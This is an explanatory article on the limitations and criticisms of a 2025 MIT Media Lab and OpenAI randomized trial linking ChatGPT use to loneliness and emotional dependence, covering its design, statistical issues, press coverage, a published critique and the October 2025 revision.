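# Limitations and criticisms of Cathy Mengying Fang's 2025 trial of chatbot use and loneliness

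## March 2025: the trial, its first results and the limits its authors listed

In March 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a randomized trial of chatbot use and loneliness. For four weeks, 981 adults in the United States talked with ChatGPT and answered questionnaires about their social lives and their attachment to the chatbot. The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how long each person talked, so this finding did not come from the randomized part of the trial, and critics soon disputed its meaning. In October 2025 the researchers changed their main results.

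The trial's lead author, Cathy Mengying Fang, is a graduate student in the Media Lab's Fluid Interfaces group. She studies how conversational and voice-based AI systems affect behavior, health and wellbeing, according to her staff profile, MIT Media Lab's *Mengying (Cathy) Fang*. Six of her co-authors work at the Media Lab and four at OpenAI, so the company helped study its own product. A joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), came out on 21 March. The first version of the paper, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, is dated 25 March and is called the "March version" below. Much of the same team described the trial more briefly, and explained how they estimated time spent with the chatbot, in a companion report, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025),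 *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

### Design

The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and told them to talk with it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants could use it for longer if they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot and a type of conversation.

The trial used three types of chatbot. One group had ordinary ChatGPT with voice switched off. The other two groups had voice versions that differed only in a short hidden instruction to the model. The neutral voice was instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep emotions in check, while the engaging voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's feelings. Voice users could still type, because the researchers had no technical way to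 prevent it.

The conversations also came in three types. Some participants chose their own topics, some received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combining the three chatbots with the three conversation types gave nine assigned conditions, with about 109 people in each by the end. Fang and colleagues call text and open-ended conversation the "control" conditions, but people in those conditions also used a chatbot.

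Random assignment allows a trial like this to support conclusions about causes. When researchers assign people to voice or text at random, the groups start out alike on average, both in the traits researchers measure and in those they never thought of. If the voice group is then less dependent than the text group, the voice is the likely reason. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned. They did not assign daily duration (the average minutes a day a person spent with the chatbot), and people who choose to talk longer may differ in many other ways from people who stop at five minutes. Random assignment also can't show whether chatbot use caused changes in the whole sample over the four weeks, because no group went without a chatbot.

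The two research questions that the team registered before the trial fit this design. They are about whether the type of chatbot and the type of conversation matter, not about heavy use.

The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire. For loneliness, participants rated how often statements such as "I lack companionship" applied to them. For socializing, they counted the relatives and friends they had seen or heard from in the past week, could confide in, or could ask for help. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it; one item reads "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences, such as lost sleep or neglected tasks.

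### Results in the March version

Most of the March version's results are regression coefficients, written β. A regression coefficient is the estimated difference in an outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in some predictor, with the other predictors held fixed. The main model has roughly this form:

final score = constant + β₁ × baseline + β₂ × assigned condition + β₃ × daily duration + β₄ × age + β₅ × gender

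The baseline is each participant's score on the same measure at the start. For an assigned condition, β is the difference in scale points between two conditions, such as the engaging voice and text. For daily duration, the unit is one standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' durations spread around the average.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Scale | Mean starting score (standard deviation) | β for daily duration |
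|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1–4 | 2.22 (0.77) | 0.03 |
| Socializing | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0–5 | 3.23 (0.92) | -0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, "craving" items | 1–5 | 1.45 (0.73) | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1–5 | 1.20 (0.35) | 0.04 |

Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day had worse final scores on all four outcomes (p < 0.0001 for each). Chance alone would very rarely produce associations this strong. The associations were small, however. A participant whose daily use was one standard deviation above average finished 0.03 points lonelier than a comparable participant with average use, a difference of about 4% of the spread in loneliness at the start. The equivalent figure for emotional dependence was about 14%. In their joint summary, the two institutions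 called the findings on extended use "correlations, while not causal".

Across the whole sample, loneliness and socializing each fell by about 0.02 of a point per week (β = -0.02), according to a separate model of the weekly scores. Over four weeks, each decline adds up to about 0.08 of a point, on a scale three points wide for loneliness and five points wide for socializing.

In the March version, Fang and colleagues also report several advantages of voice over text. With daily duration held fixed, people with the neutral voice finished 0.04 points less lonely than text users, with emotional dependence 0.07 points lower and problematic use 0.03 points lower. For the engaging voice, the differences were 0.03, 0.11 and 0.04 points. These advantages shrank among people who talked longer. Longer use was associated with a steeper drop in socializing and a steeper rise in problematic use with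 the neutral voice than with text. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones were associated with slightly more loneliness (0.03) but less emotional dependence (-0.06) and less problematic use (-0.03).

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they hold daily duration fixed, and duration is partly a result of the assignment. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. Comparing text and voice users of equal duration therefore tends to match relatively keen text users with relatively reluctant voice users, and random assignment does not ensure that these two groups are alike.

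The voice results also have a statistical problem. The differences between voice and text, and between conversation types, reach statistical significance only in the model of final scores, and none do in the model of weekly scores. The final-score model should have one row of data for each of the 981 participants, but its residual degrees of freedom (rows minus estimated coefficients) are 4,896. With nine coefficients, this implies 4,905 rows, or exactly five per participant. Counting everyone five times makes the estimates look more certain than they are, by a factor of about 2.2. After a correction of that size, the advantage of voice in loneliness would no longer be significant, but the lower emotional dependence with the engaging voice and all four associations with daily duration would be. This makes it less surprising that the October revision reports no significant effects of the assigned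 conditions.

### The authors' list of limitations

Fang and colleagues name six limitations. The first and most serious is that the trial had no comparison group of people who used no chatbot over the same weeks. They point out that holidays or the time of year could account for the average changes in loneliness and socializing. Taking part in the study could also account for them, since a month of paid daily tasks and questions about one's feelings may change how a person answers. The small fall in loneliness is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT relieves loneliness, nor is the fall in socializing evidence that it displaces friends. The lack of such a group also affects the comparisons between conditions. If voice users finished less dependent than text users, voice may have done some good or text some harm, and only a comparison with people who used no chatbot could show which. Phang and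 colleagues say they would add such a group if they ran the trial again.

Phang and colleagues concede that 28 days may be too short to measure any meaningful change in wellbeing. For example, two of the socializing questionnaire's three questions about friends are about how many a person could confide in or call on for help, and those numbers rarely change within a month. A small or absent effect at day 28 therefore does not rule out a larger one after a year. Some of what participants reported may also have been a response to novelty that would wear off, since nearly 70% of them had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.

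People in the trial had to talk to the chatbot in a mode, and often about a topic, that they had not chosen. Phang and colleagues expect this to have dampened emotional engagement, which in ordinary life is mostly voluntary. If they are right, the trial understates what happens when lonely people seek out a chatbot for company. The researchers also did not record where or when people talked. Typing is more discreet than speaking, so text users may have been freer to raise private matters in public, and a difference between text and voice could come from the setting. The trial tested only ChatGPT, with OpenAI's safety measures in place. A companion app, built to act as a friend or partner, may affect its users differently.

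### Who took part

The team recruited people through CloudResearch, an online platform that supplies study participants, and paid them $100 for completing the trial. All were adults in the United States who spoke fluent English. Their mean age was 39.9, and fewer than one in ten were between 18 and 25. The trial therefore supports no conclusions about teenagers, and few about other countries or languages.

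Few participants were experienced users of companion chatbots. Of the 903 people who answered the question, 71.5% had never used one and only 52 used one at least daily, or about six people in each of the nine assigned conditions. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people with more experience of companion chatbots finished with higher emotional dependence (β = 0.12), so the trial has the least evidence about the people who may be most at risk.

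Fang and colleagues did not list dropout as a limitation, although only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) completed the trial. In the March version, they reported excluding participants who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, returned surveys late, or strayed from their assigned mode. Phang and colleagues describe a looser standard, which required only ten conversations over the four weeks and keeping up with the surveys. On either account, the final sample consists of people willing to keep to a daily routine for a month.

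That limits how far the results extend to other people, and it may also have made the groups less comparable. Random assignment made the groups similar at enrollment, but everyone who left did so afterward. If talkative people quit the text condition out of boredom while shy people quit the voice conditions, the remaining groups were no longer alike. The nine conditions ended up similar in size, the smallest with 99 people, so no single condition lost an unusual number of participants. But the March version has no analysis of whether different kinds of people left different conditions.

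### Questionnaires and message times

Participants reported all four outcomes themselves. Fang and colleagues write that self-report assumes accurate and truthful answers, "which is not always the case". This caution is easy to miss because it appears under "Impact" rather than "Limitations". The companion report lists the problem among its limitations, as does *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the version of the joint summary on the MIT Media Lab's site.

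Participants knew they were in a study of chatbots, and the questionnaires asked them directly whether they were emotionally dependent on one. Some may have denied an embarrassing attachment, and others may have noticed one only because the question came up every week. The measure of socializing was also a count from memory, so the trial has no direct record of whether anyone saw their friends less.

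Daily duration does not have this weakness, because the researchers estimated it from the conversations themselves. They counted the gap between two messages as time spent if it was no longer than a minute, and counted 15 seconds if it was longer. Phang and colleagues checked this rule against the true length of voice recordings and found that it tends to underestimate. They add that it may underestimate text use even more, because a person can spend several minutes composing one long question that counts as 15 seconds. The rule may therefore account for part of the difference in minutes between text and voice.

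### Late starting scores and minimal use

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and socializing before the trial began, but first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, explaining that they wanted to capture these after some use of the assigned chatbot. The choice is understandable, since people can't miss a chatbot they haven't tried. But any dependence that formed in the first seven days became part of the baseline, which the statistical model adjusts for. The trial therefore can't show how much dependence four weeks of use produced, only how scores changed over the last three. Differences between voice and text may also have begun in that first week, in which case the baseline scores already include part of the effect under study.

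Those scores were also close to the scales' minimum of 1, averaging 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. Most participants had almost no room to improve, which made any reduction hard to detect. With averages this low, a minority with higher scores can account for much of the change, and a coefficient for the whole sample describes neither that minority nor the other participants well.

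Use of the chatbot was just as modest. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day against a required minimum of five, with individual averages ranging from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. The daily survey enforced the minimum by showing the button for the next page only after five minutes. Phang and colleagues observe that most participants mainly aimed to meet the requirement, while a small group went far beyond it. Over much of the range, differences in daily duration may therefore reflect how closely people followed instructions or how quickly they typed, more than how much they wanted to talk to the chatbot. Comparing people who talked for four minutes with people who talked for six is not a good test of heavy use.

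The trial had few heavy users, and even they used the chatbot only moderately. The researchers monitored daily usage for extreme cases and found none, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The trial therefore has no data on people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

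## March to May 2025: the dispute over whether heavier use caused harm

A correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness can mean that the chatbot made people lonelier, that lonely people used it more, or that something else led to both. The March version allowed all three readings. In the abstract, Fang and colleagues write that higher daily use "correlated with" worse results on all four outcomes. But they use the verb "impacts" in a results heading about usage and loneliness, and they open the discussion by claiming that extended daily interactions "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". In the conclusion, they return to correlational wording, "associated with".

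The joint summary is also uneven about causation. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI rule out a causal reading of the findings on extended use, but in the same paragraph they write that people who attach strongly in relationships were more likely to "experience negative effects from chatbot use".

### Press coverage and Fang's warning

Journalists varied in how closely they kept to the cautious wording. Bloomberg's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* said that heavier use "may correspond with" loneliness and that the direction of cause was unclear. The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, suggested causation, but the article quoted the abstract's "correlated" a few lines later. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* went further, reporting that higher use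 "led to" loneliness, although it also mentioned the missing control group. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists coverage that includes a Vice headline about people "Becoming Emotionally Addicted", although the trial had no very heavy users.

Gizmodo got one result backwards in *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds*, reporting that people who were lonely before the study felt worse after it. Fang and colleagues report that these participants' loneliness scores fell. That fall is not evidence of a benefit either, because people with an extreme score on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because part of any extreme score comes from chance, such as a bad week or a careless answer.

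Fang told Bloomberg that the researchers were wary of people concluding that more chatbot use necessarily does harm, because the study did not control the amount of time people used the chatbot as a main factor and had no control group of people who used no chatbot. Controlling the time must mean assigning it here, since the statistical model did adjust for daily duration. The first reason bears more directly on the headlines, because a group without a chatbot could have shown whether a few minutes of assigned use a day changes loneliness, but not what longer use does unless the researchers had assigned that too.

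Two months later, in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), Fang asked, "Is loneliness causing the increase in usage", or is it the other way round? She said follow-up research would have to find out. The March version also contains a third possibility, by analogy with earlier research on the internet: "Loneliness is both a cause and effect of problematic internet use." If chatbots are similar, heavy use does some harm, but the correlation overstates it.

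The same article includes a comment from Madeline Reinecke, an Oxford researcher who studies relations between people and AI and had no part in the trial. She argued that chatbots tailored to users' beliefs could make people dependent, and that users might come to expect the same agreeableness from other humans. Heavy use could plausibly cause harm this way, but the trial did not test it because the researchers did not vary the chatbot's agreeableness separately.

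### The critique in Frontiers in Medicine

The first published critique, by Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Frontiers in Medicine* on 22 May. Its five authors, who work at universities in Israel and Britain, praise the trial's design but argue that the findings do not support claims of harm. *Correction*, published in June, amended their listed affiliations and left the argument unchanged.

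Ophir and colleagues' central objection is reverse causation, the possibility that loneliness leads to heavier chatbot use. Fang's team did not assign how long participants used the chatbot each day, so people who were already lonely or distressed may have talked to it more. Ophir and colleagues consider this more likely than harm from the chatbot. They also object to the statistical model, the choice of reference condition, the size of the effects and the idea that a few minutes a day could do much damage. Some of these objections are stronger than others, and the one about the statistical model is wrong as stated.

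### Final scores or changes in scores

Fang and colleagues modeled each participant's final score and adjusted for the baseline. Ophir and colleagues argue that such a model cannot separate the effects of chatbot use from distress that participants already had. They say that modeling the change in score would partly solve the problem.

They illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. That is a large improvement, but 22 is still higher than most people's score (the average at the start was about 18). If Jonny used the chatbot heavily, the regression would supposedly link heavy use with loneliness and miss the improvement.

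A little algebra shows why this is mistaken. Let Y₁ be the baseline, Y₂ the final score, D daily duration and e the part of the final score that the model leaves unexplained. Leaving out the other predictors, the model is:

Y₂ = a + bY₁ + cD + e

Subtracting Y₁ from both sides turns it into a model of change:

Y₂ − Y₁ = a + (b − 1)Y₁ + cD + e

Only the coefficient on the baseline differs. The coefficient on duration, c, and its margin of error are the same in both equations. Switching to change scores would have given Fang and colleagues exactly the same result for daily duration, as long as the model included the baseline.

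Jonny's case would in fact push c toward a benefit of chatbot use if Jonny was a heavy user. In the March version, the coefficient on baseline loneliness is 0.877, which implies a final score of about 30 for someone who starts at 32. Jonny finishes at 22, about eight points less lonely than predicted.

Ophir and colleagues may have had in mind a change score without the baseline on the right-hand side:

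Y₂ − Y₁ = a + cD + e

This is a different model, which tests whether heavy users changed more than light users, regardless of where each group started. The two models can disagree, a puzzle known as Lord's paradox. If lonelier people do use the chatbot more, as Ophir and colleagues think likely, heavy users' scores will tend to fall through regression to the mean, and the unadjusted model will attribute that fall to the chatbot. The proposed remedy could therefore replace a false finding of harm with a false finding of benefit. Suppose that baseline loneliness has a correlation of 0.2 with duration, and that duration has no effect. With a baseline coefficient of 0.877, the unadjusted model would still show heavy users improving by about 0.02 points for each standard deviation of duration.

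Their suggestion to keep the week of measurement in the later models is more useful. With weekly scores and minutes, the researchers could check whether people used the chatbot more before they became lonelier or only afterward. This still would not show that heavier use caused the loneliness, because something else could have caused both.

### Why reverse causation is still possible

People who were lonely from the start may have used the chatbot more and still been lonely at the end. Adjusting for baseline loneliness corrects for this simplest form of reverse causation, but only to the extent that the questionnaire measured loneliness accurately.

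Here is an illustrative example, with assumed numbers. Suppose that chatbot use has no effect on loneliness at all, that true loneliness does not change over the four weeks, and that it has a correlation of 0.2 with daily duration. Suppose also that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. The noise weakens the correlation between measured loneliness and duration to 0.2 × √0.9, or about 0.19. The correlation between the two loneliness scores is 0.9. The standardized coefficient on duration, in a model that adjusts for the measured baseline, is then:

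(0.19 − 0.9 × 0.19) / (1 − 0.19²) ≈ 0.02

The true coefficient is zero, but the estimated one is not, because two people with the same measured baseline may not be equally lonely. The one who uses the chatbot more is, on average, slightly lonelier than measured at baseline. Some of that hidden loneliness shows up in the final measurement, and the statistical model includes it in the estimated effect of chatbot use.

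On the loneliness scale, 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.015 points, half of the 0.03 in the March version. A reliability of 0.9 roughly fits the baseline coefficient of 0.877, since scores from a much noisier questionnaire would predict later scores less well. Measurement error alone could produce the full 0.03 only if the correlation between loneliness and duration were about 0.35. That seems high for a trial in which most people did little more than the required five minutes, so measurement error probably explains only part of the association.

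The baseline also can't capture later events. Someone who goes through a breakup or loses a job in the second week may become lonelier and also have more time and reason to talk to a chatbot. As another illustration, if only 5% of participants had such an experience, and it raised their loneliness by half a point and their daily duration by one standard deviation, it would add a spurious 0.024 points or so to the coefficient (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5). Together with the measurement error in the first example, this would more than account for the reported association with loneliness, even if the chatbot caused no harm.

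Stable traits are another possible explanation. According to Bloomberg, the researchers found that people who get more attached in human relationships and trust the chatbot more were more likely to feel lonely and dependent on it. The main model adjusts for age and gender but not for either of these traits. If they also lead people to talk longer, they explain part of the association with duration.

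Duration has a larger association with emotional dependence, at 0.10 points, and noise of the kind in the first example would produce only about 0.015 points of that. But reverse causation is also more direct, since a person who feels a need for the chatbot will naturally open it more often. Some participants may already have been attached, and still growing more so, when the researchers took the late baseline for dependence. Longer use may well have deepened that attachment. The trial can't show how much of the 0.10 points comes from use increasing dependence and how much from dependence increasing use.

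A coefficient this small can arise without any causal effect, though this does not prove that the association is spurious. A very small p-value is evidence only against chance, so it does not rule out a false coefficient caused by measurement error or unmeasured events. A larger sample would only make such a coefficient look more certain.

### Which condition to compare with

Fang and colleagues used open-ended conversation as the reference for the other two conversation types. Ophir and colleagues object that people in that condition could talk about personal matters, so the control could overlap with the treatment. They would prefer to use the non-personal condition as a kind of placebo. They add that a waiting-list group would not be enough, because it could not separate the effect of talking to a chatbot at all from the effect of talking to it about personal matters.

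Changing the reference condition would not change the fitted model. Readers can already calculate the difference between personal and non-personal conversation by subtracting one coefficient from the other, though they would need more than the published coefficients to work out its margin of error. The objection is therefore about which comparison deserves attention. Ophir and colleagues are right that the non-personal condition is the cleaner comparison for testing whether personal conversation has a special effect. Open-ended conversation is closer to how people ordinarily use ChatGPT, so it is a reasonable reference for a different question. A waiting-list group could represent people who use no chatbot, which neither condition can do.

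Their preference follows from their subject, which is AI therapy, but the trial tested a general-purpose chatbot.

Ophir and colleagues treat the non-personal condition as the placebo. They find that as daily duration rises, loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use appear to worsen faster in non-personal conversations than in personal ones, and only socializing holds up better. They take this as a sign that personal conversation is, if anything, more benign. But they acknowledge that the difference is statistically significant for only one of the three outcomes that worsen faster. The pattern also depends on daily duration, so it is open to the same doubts about cause that they raise elsewhere. People who talk to a chatbot for a long time about historical events, when five minutes would do, may differ from people who talk for a long time about their own lives.

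### How large the associations are

The March version is inconsistent about the unit for daily duration, which determines whether a coefficient is large or small. One appendix table labels duration in minutes, but Fang and colleagues use standard deviations in their description of the analysis and in the tables with the main results. If the coefficient for loneliness were 0.03 per minute, a person who talked for 15 minutes a day would finish 0.3 points lonelier than one who talked for five, which is about 40% of the spread in loneliness at the start. If it were 0.03 per standard deviation, a one-standard-deviation difference in daily duration would correspond to only 0.03 points, which is very little.

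Ophir and colleagues call the effects uniformly small and probably too small to matter in practice. They cite the strongest interaction they found, a β of 0.05 for non-personal conversation and socializing, and equate it with a correlation of about 0.05. This is incorrect because the 0.05 is a difference between two slopes. With each additional standard deviation of duration, socializing declined 0.05 points less in non-personal conversations than in open-ended ones. The coefficient also isn't standardized. Dividing it by the standard deviation of socializing, 0.92, gives 0.054, which is close to the original value only because 0.92 is close to one.

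The shortcut fails badly for outcomes with a narrower spread. Problematic use has a standard deviation of only 0.35, so a coefficient of 0.05 would be about 0.14 standard deviations. The example also differs from the result that made headlines, the overall association between duration and each outcome. In standard deviations, those associations are about 0.04 for loneliness, 0.05 for socializing, 0.11 for problematic use and 0.14 for emotional dependence. Ophir and colleagues are right that all four are small. But the two that concern attachment to the chatbot are two to three times as large as the two that concern social life, although the press mostly wrote about loneliness.

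A small average effect could still matter, because it can hide a strong effect on a few people. AI Frontiers reported from the joint research that the top tenth of users by total time were almost three times as likely as the bottom tenth to feel distress if ChatGPT was unavailable. And as Nolan noted, ChatGPT had around 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a slight average harm would add up. But both points matter only if the associations are at least partly causal, so effect size cannot settle the dispute.

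### Whether a few minutes a day could do harm

Ophir and colleagues find it implausible that about five minutes of use a day could make people lonelier or dependent. They find it more plausible that distressed people sought the chatbot out. The low usage is a reason to doubt a large effect, but it also weakens their explanation, because if most people stopped soon after the required minimum, they weren't seeking the chatbot out much.

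Ophir and colleagues' argument also conflicts with their conclusion. They say the trial's main lesson should be that participants were, on average, less lonely afterward, especially with the engaging voice, and they find this consistent with the long-standing clinical view that people benefit from expressing emotion and feeling heard. But if five minutes a day is too little to do harm, it is hard to see why it would be enough to do good. Without a comparison group, the average fall in loneliness is also weak evidence of a benefit, yet they accept it while holding the evidence of harm to a stricter standard.

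However, they write that the lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence that chatbots are safe. They concede that four weeks is too short to reveal lasting dependence or withdrawal from other people, that heavier use might have different effects, and that people in serious distress might be more vulnerable than the average participant. They also worry more broadly about repeating the alarm over children's screen time, which they believe went further than the evidence supported.

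For future trials, they recommend clearer placebo conditions, outcomes that measure change, comparison groups that receive conventional psychological treatment and, most importantly for this dispute, assigning people different amounts of use. The last would address the problem Fang named to Bloomberg in March. Fang and her colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, but the abstract of their October revision describes the heavier users as people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more".

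## October 2025: the revised paper finds no significant effects of the assigned conditions

On 2 October 2025 the team posted a second version of the paper. In the March version, both the type of chatbot and the type of conversation appeared to affect the outcomes. In the new abstract, Fang and colleagues write that "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". They report that people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more" had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Both versions use the same 981 participants and the same four outcomes, so the difference comes from the analysis.

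The title of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adds one word, "Extended", to the March title.

| | March version | October revision |
|---|---|---|
| Main model adjusts for | Baseline, daily duration, age, gender | Baseline, age, gender |
| Voice against text | Voice users less lonely, less dependent and with less problematic use; advantages shrink with longer use | No significant effect |
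| Conversation type | Personal conversations go with slightly more loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use | No significant effect |
| Longer daily use | Worse results on all four outcomes | Consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition |
| Personal traits | Attachment tendencies and trust in the chatbot go with worse outcomes | Trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it go with worse outcomes |

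### Why removing duration matters

Fang and colleagues do not explain the new model in their abstract, but it has a good statistical justification, whether or not that was their reason for using it. Voice users talked longer than text users, so controlling for minutes of use compares keen text users with more reluctant voice users, which undoes the randomization.

An invented example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose that half of participants are keen on chatbots and half are reserved. Reserved people talk for four minutes a day with text and six with voice, and keen people for six with text and eight with voice. Suppose also that neither the chatbot nor the time spent affects emotional dependence, so that keen people finish at 1.7 on the scale and reserved people at 1.5 with both text and voice.

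Both groups then average 1.6, so a direct comparison correctly shows no difference between text and voice. But among people who use the chatbot for six minutes a day, every text user is keen and every voice user is reserved, so voice looks 0.2 points better. A regression that holds duration fixed gives the same wrong result, and it also associates each extra minute with 0.1 points more dependence. One unmeasured trait has produced both an apparent advantage for voice and an association between longer use and dependence, two of the main patterns in the March version.

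The two kinds of comparison have a simple relationship in a linear regression:

difference with duration left free = difference with duration held fixed + (β for duration × difference in duration)

In the example, this is −0.2 + (0.1 × 2) = 0. The same formula gives a rough idea of what should happen to the March results once duration leaves the model. It requires the standard deviation of daily duration, because the March coefficients are in that unit. A value of 2.5 minutes is a reasonable assumption for a sample in which most people stayed near five minutes and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The engaging-voice group talked 1.81 minutes longer than the text group, or about 0.72 standard deviations. For emotional dependence, the March advantage of 0.11 points then shrinks to about 0.04:

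−0.11 + (0.10 × 0.72) ≈ −0.04

The table below extends this calculation to the other two outcomes on which voice had an advantage. The last column gives an approximate 95% margin of error for comparing two groups of 327 people, counting each person once. The margins assume a correlation between baseline and final scores of about 0.88 for loneliness, in line with the March coefficient on baseline loneliness, and 0.7 for the other two outcomes.

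| Engaging voice against text | March difference, duration fixed | Approximate difference, duration free | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.03 | −0.01 | ±0.06 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.11 | −0.04 | ±0.08 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | −0.01 | ±0.04 |

None of the differences in the third column exceeds its margin. If the standard deviation were 2 or 3 minutes instead of 2.5, the difference for emotional dependence would be −0.02 or −0.05, still well inside the margin. These are rough calculations, not the revision's own estimates, but they show that no special explanation is needed for why the voice results disappeared. Leaving duration out of the model removes most of voice's advantage, and counting participants correctly makes the rest too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

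For conversation type, how the model counted participants probably matters more. Even with duration held fixed, the March differences between personal and open-ended conversations on these three outcomes are smaller than the margins in the table. They reached significance in a model that seems to have counted each participant five times.

The March comparison could still be a legitimate way to test something different, whether voice is better than text minute for minute. Perhaps voice reduces dependence at any given length of use but also leads people to talk longer, and the two effects roughly cancel out. That reading assumes that people who talk longer do not differ in any unmeasured way that also affects the outcomes, and nothing in the trial's design supports that assumption. The October model does not need it. That model estimates what happens to people who get one version of the product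 rather than another, including any change in how much they use it, which is what a company or a regulator would want to know first.

### What the null result rules out

A result that is not significant is compatible with no effect, but usually also with a range of small effects, which a confidence interval shows. For loneliness, the margin of error was about 0.06 points, or about 8% of the spread in loneliness at the start, so an estimated difference of zero would have a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.06. The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence that giving people a voice chatbot instead of a text one, for a few minutes a day over four weeks, does not make a large difference to how lonely they are, but it is poor evidence about differences of 0.02 or 0.03 points.

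For loneliness at least, the data do not show that how long people use a chatbot matters more than which chatbot they use. A reader could easily conclude from the new abstract that only the amount of use matters, because Fang and colleagues report no effects of the conditions and then introduce the finding on heavier users with the word "Instead". But the trial could measure the association with duration much more precisely, because that estimate draws on all 981 people, while a comparison of voice with text divides them into groups. On the same assumptions as above, the margin for the duration coefficient in loneliness is only about ±0.02. A coefficient of 0.03 would therefore be significant for duration, while a difference of 0.03 between two chatbots would not be.

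The null result also covers only differences between the three chatbot versions. The trial would have produced the same result if all three had made people lonelier to the same degree. A new statistical model can't make up for the lack of a comparison group that used no chatbot, or for the trial's other limits.

The null result may have occurred because the conditions were too similar to matter. Fang and colleagues report in the abstract that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions, so the assignment did change the conversations, but it is harder to judge whether it changed them enough. A chatbot given a short instruction to sound warm and used for about six minutes a day is a mild treatment compared with a companion app that remembers its user and plays a romantic partner.

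### Registered questions and multiple tests

The team registered two questions, about the effects of chatbot type and conversation type, and the October revision reports that the trial detected neither effect. The finding on daily duration is outside both questions and should be given less weight, as an exploratory result, even though it is now the most prominent finding in the abstract.

However, researchers can register a question without specifying how they will analyze the data. The March and October models addressed the same questions with the same participants but led to different conclusions, so the results depended heavily on the choice of predictors. Preregistration works best when researchers also commit to a statistical model before they see any results. Otherwise they can, without intending to mislead, favor a model because its results look more interesting. The October change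 at least went the other way, since the team gave up several significant differences that journalists and other researchers had already repeated and reported a null result instead.

The number of tests is another reason to prefer the later result. Comparing two voice conditions with text, and two conversation types with open-ended conversation, makes four comparisons. With four outcomes, that is 16 tests, not counting tests of whether the differences depend on duration. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. The real figure is somewhat lower because the tests overlap. Both voice comparisons use the same text users, and a person who scores high on emotional dependence tends to score high on problematic use. A Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold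 by the number of tests, so a significant result here would need a p-value below about 0.003.

Correcting for multiple tests makes significance harder to reach, so it could weaken the positive results in the March version but would not change the null result in October. It would affect the four associations with duration unequally. With each participant counted once, the March coefficients for emotional dependence and problematic use would still be five or six times their standard errors, enough to survive any reasonable correction. The coefficient for loneliness, the association that made the headlines, would be about two and a half times its standard error, which is borderline even after a correction for only four tests.

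### The finding about heavier users

The revision's most useful addition to the claim about duration is the word "voluntarily", because it puts the caution about time of use that Fang gave Bloomberg in March into the abstract. The new model corrects the comparison between conditions, but the association between duration and the outcomes could still reflect reverse causation.

Random assignment allows an indirect test of whether longer use causes emotional dependence. On the assumption above, the engaging-voice group's daily use was about 0.72 standard deviations higher than the text group's. If extra minutes caused dependence at the rate of the March coefficient, and the two chatbots were otherwise equivalent, the engaging-voice group should have finished about 0.07 points more dependent. In the table, it finished about 0.04 points less dependent, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.04.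 The test can't show whether the extra minutes did less harm than the correlation suggests or something about voice offset the harm. It is also rough, because the method of estimating minutes may have undercounted text use and so exaggerated the difference in duration. But it gives some reason to doubt that the whole association with emotional dependence is an effect of use.

The phrase "regardless of assigned condition" implies that the pattern was similar in every condition, although in March two of the associations looked steeper with the neutral voice than with text. The new wording may be right, but a trial needs far more people to show that an association is the same in several groups than to show that it exists overall. It is safer to conclude that the trial has no convincing evidence that the associations differed between conditions.

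The findings on personal traits are also correlational. In the revision, people who trusted the chatbot more and were more socially attracted to it, meaning they could see it as a friend, tended to do worse. OpenAI cautions in its summary that the study's design cannot establish causation for such factors. People may come to depend on a chatbot because they trust it, or trust it because they already depend on it.

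### Title and later use of the results

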